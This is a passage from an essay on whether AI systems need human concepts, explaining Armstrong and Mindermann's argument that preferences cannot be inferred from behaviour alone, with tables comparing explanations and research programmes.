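However, the second assistant doesn't have to share her concept. It can keep sorting food by ingredients as long as it knows that she sorts food differently. This supports the weaker reading of concept alignment, which says that a system needs an accurate model of human concepts. Whether the system would do better to think in those concepts remains an open question.

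Andrea Wynn, Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths tested something closer to the stronger reading in work first published in 2023. They asked people to rate written descriptions of actions on qualities such as morality, then used the ratings as rewards for learning agents. They also collected judgements from people and several language models of how similar the actions were. Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's chose fewer bad actions while learning the ratings, and better predicted the ratings of actions they had not tried. The result held for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness.

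Human-like similarity judgements could plausibly help an agent learn which actions are wrong. An agent that learns that stealing a bicycle is bad can avoid stealing a car only if it treats the two as alike, and an agent that groups actions by vehicle might put car theft with car repair. Muttenthaler and colleagues' image models also learned from fewer examples after training on human similarity judgements. But people probably take morality into account when they judge which actions are alike, so an agent with human-like similarities may have received some of the moral information in advance. A stricter test would use similarity judgements about the objects and movements involved, from people told to ignore right and wrong.

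If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is correct, capable systems will learn many human concepts without special effort, and researchers can concentrate on those that depend on human purposes, as "property" probably does.

### Telling a mistake from a preference

The shopping assistant assumed that the woman's choices made sense given how she saw the sweets. But people also act against their own interests, so a system meant to help them has to distinguish the choices that express what they want from those that are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system can't learn to do this just by observing human behaviour and choosing the simplest explanation, however much behaviour it observes.

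They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which is how the person turns wants into actions. A planner can be perfectly rational or full of biases. A reward and planner together fit the behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces it. Suppose Dan always takes cake when the office kitchen has both cake and fruit. The last explanation below is the one Dan would give.

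| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How Dan chooses | How to help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes what has the highest reward | Bring cake |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes what has the lowest reward | Bring fruit |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever the rewards | Nothing helps or harms him |
| Weak-willed | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest reward unless he can see cake | Hide the cake |

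All four readings fit, and the first three would fit any behaviour. One can always assign a reward of 1 to the action the person takes and 0 to the others, reverse both the reward's signs and the planner, or put the whole behaviour into the planner and leave the reward empty. On the anti-rational reading, a man who rushes his sick daughter to hospital wants her to die and consistently acts against that wish. More observations don't help the system choose between the readings, even if it knows what Dan would do in every possible situation.

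The anti-rational reading seems absurdly contrived, so one would expect a preference for simple explanations to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, written *K*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who has a planner *p* and a reward *R* that fit can calculate the behaviour π from them. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself: *K*(*p*, *R*) ≥ *K*(π) − *c*, where *c* is a small constant that doesn't depend on the person.
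2. The indifferent explanation consists of the behaviour and a reward of zero, so its complexity is at most *K*(π) plus another small constant.
3. The rational explanation adds only an instruction to reward whatever the behaviour includes, and the anti-rational one adds two minus signs.
4. So all three are about as simple as any fitting explanation can be.

The true explanation is probably longer than the three degenerate ones, since it also has to specify which of Dan's actions are lapses. A system that favours short explanations would then tend to select one of the degenerate ones.

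Physicists also choose between theories that fit the same observations, and one could presumably construct silly combinations of laws and starting conditions that predict exactly what the sensible ones do. An engineer building a bridge can use either of two theories that make the same predictions about everything. But a system meant to help Dan needs to know the reward by itself, and explanations that predict all the same actions from him differ completely on what would be good for him.

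Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system can't learn what people want from their behaviour alone and needs some further assumption about what they want. One reply is that people can supply this assumption through labelled examples. A researcher could tell the system that Dan wanted to eat less sugar and gave in, that the father wanted his daughter to live, and do the same for thousands of other cases. Language models have already been trained on millions of such descriptions in novels, diaries and advice columns. If asked about Dan, a chatbot would probably suggest moving the cake to a cupboard.

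This reply works, but only because it adds the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann asked for. Dan's statement that he regrets the cake is one more piece of behaviour, and the anti-rational explanation still fits if he also reports the opposite of what he feels. To use the statement as a label, the system has to assume that what people say about their motives is mostly true. Everyone makes this assumption about friends and relatives, and it is enough to rule out the three degenerate explanations.

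People's explanations of behaviour can be unreliable in detail. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why, they cited qualities of the stockings, and almost all denied that position could have affected them. A system that learned from these explanations as labels would wrongly attribute the effect of position to the stockings' qualities. Researchers can correct some such labels with experiments like this one. In other cases, such as whether someone who works every weekend is ambitious or unable to stop, the people who know them best may disagree, and more labels would only reproduce the disagreement.

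As with categories, the system needs only a rough idea of what people are like, not human biases of its own, and it can get that idea from what people have written.

### What each position would have developers do

The five main positions on what understanding requires suggest different research programmes, but a developer could pursue several at once. For example, a developer who thinks competence is enough for understanding could still trace a model's internal states to find out where it will fail. Better labels for human motives could be welcome even to someone who thinks a system must have needs to understand.

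| Position | Where it expects AI to fail | What it would test | What it would build |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body is required | Judging force, movement and anything else that people rarely put into words | Whether a system that acts learns more than one that receives the same information as recordings | Robots that handle objects while they learn the words for them |
| Needs are required | Deciding what matters when nobody has said, and treating harm to others as a reason to stop | Whether a system keeps its internal states stable, and whether it helps others when no designer has coupled it to them | Machines that can run down or get damaged, with drives that include other people's needs |
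| Human bias is required | Extending a concept to new cases, especially where the boundary depends on human habits or purposes | Whether a system generalises a new word from one example as people do, without an instruction to imitate them | Models trained on human judgements of similarity |
| The right internal organisation suffices | Unusual cases in which a shortcut stops working | Whether the internal states behind an answer reflect the subject, and whether changing them changes the answer | Models whose workings researchers can inspect and correct |
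| Competence suffices | Wherever varied tests reveal errors, with no special weakness for feelings or bodies | Unfamiliar problems, and conduct when the model could gain by cheating | Whatever performs most reliably, with or without a body or needs |
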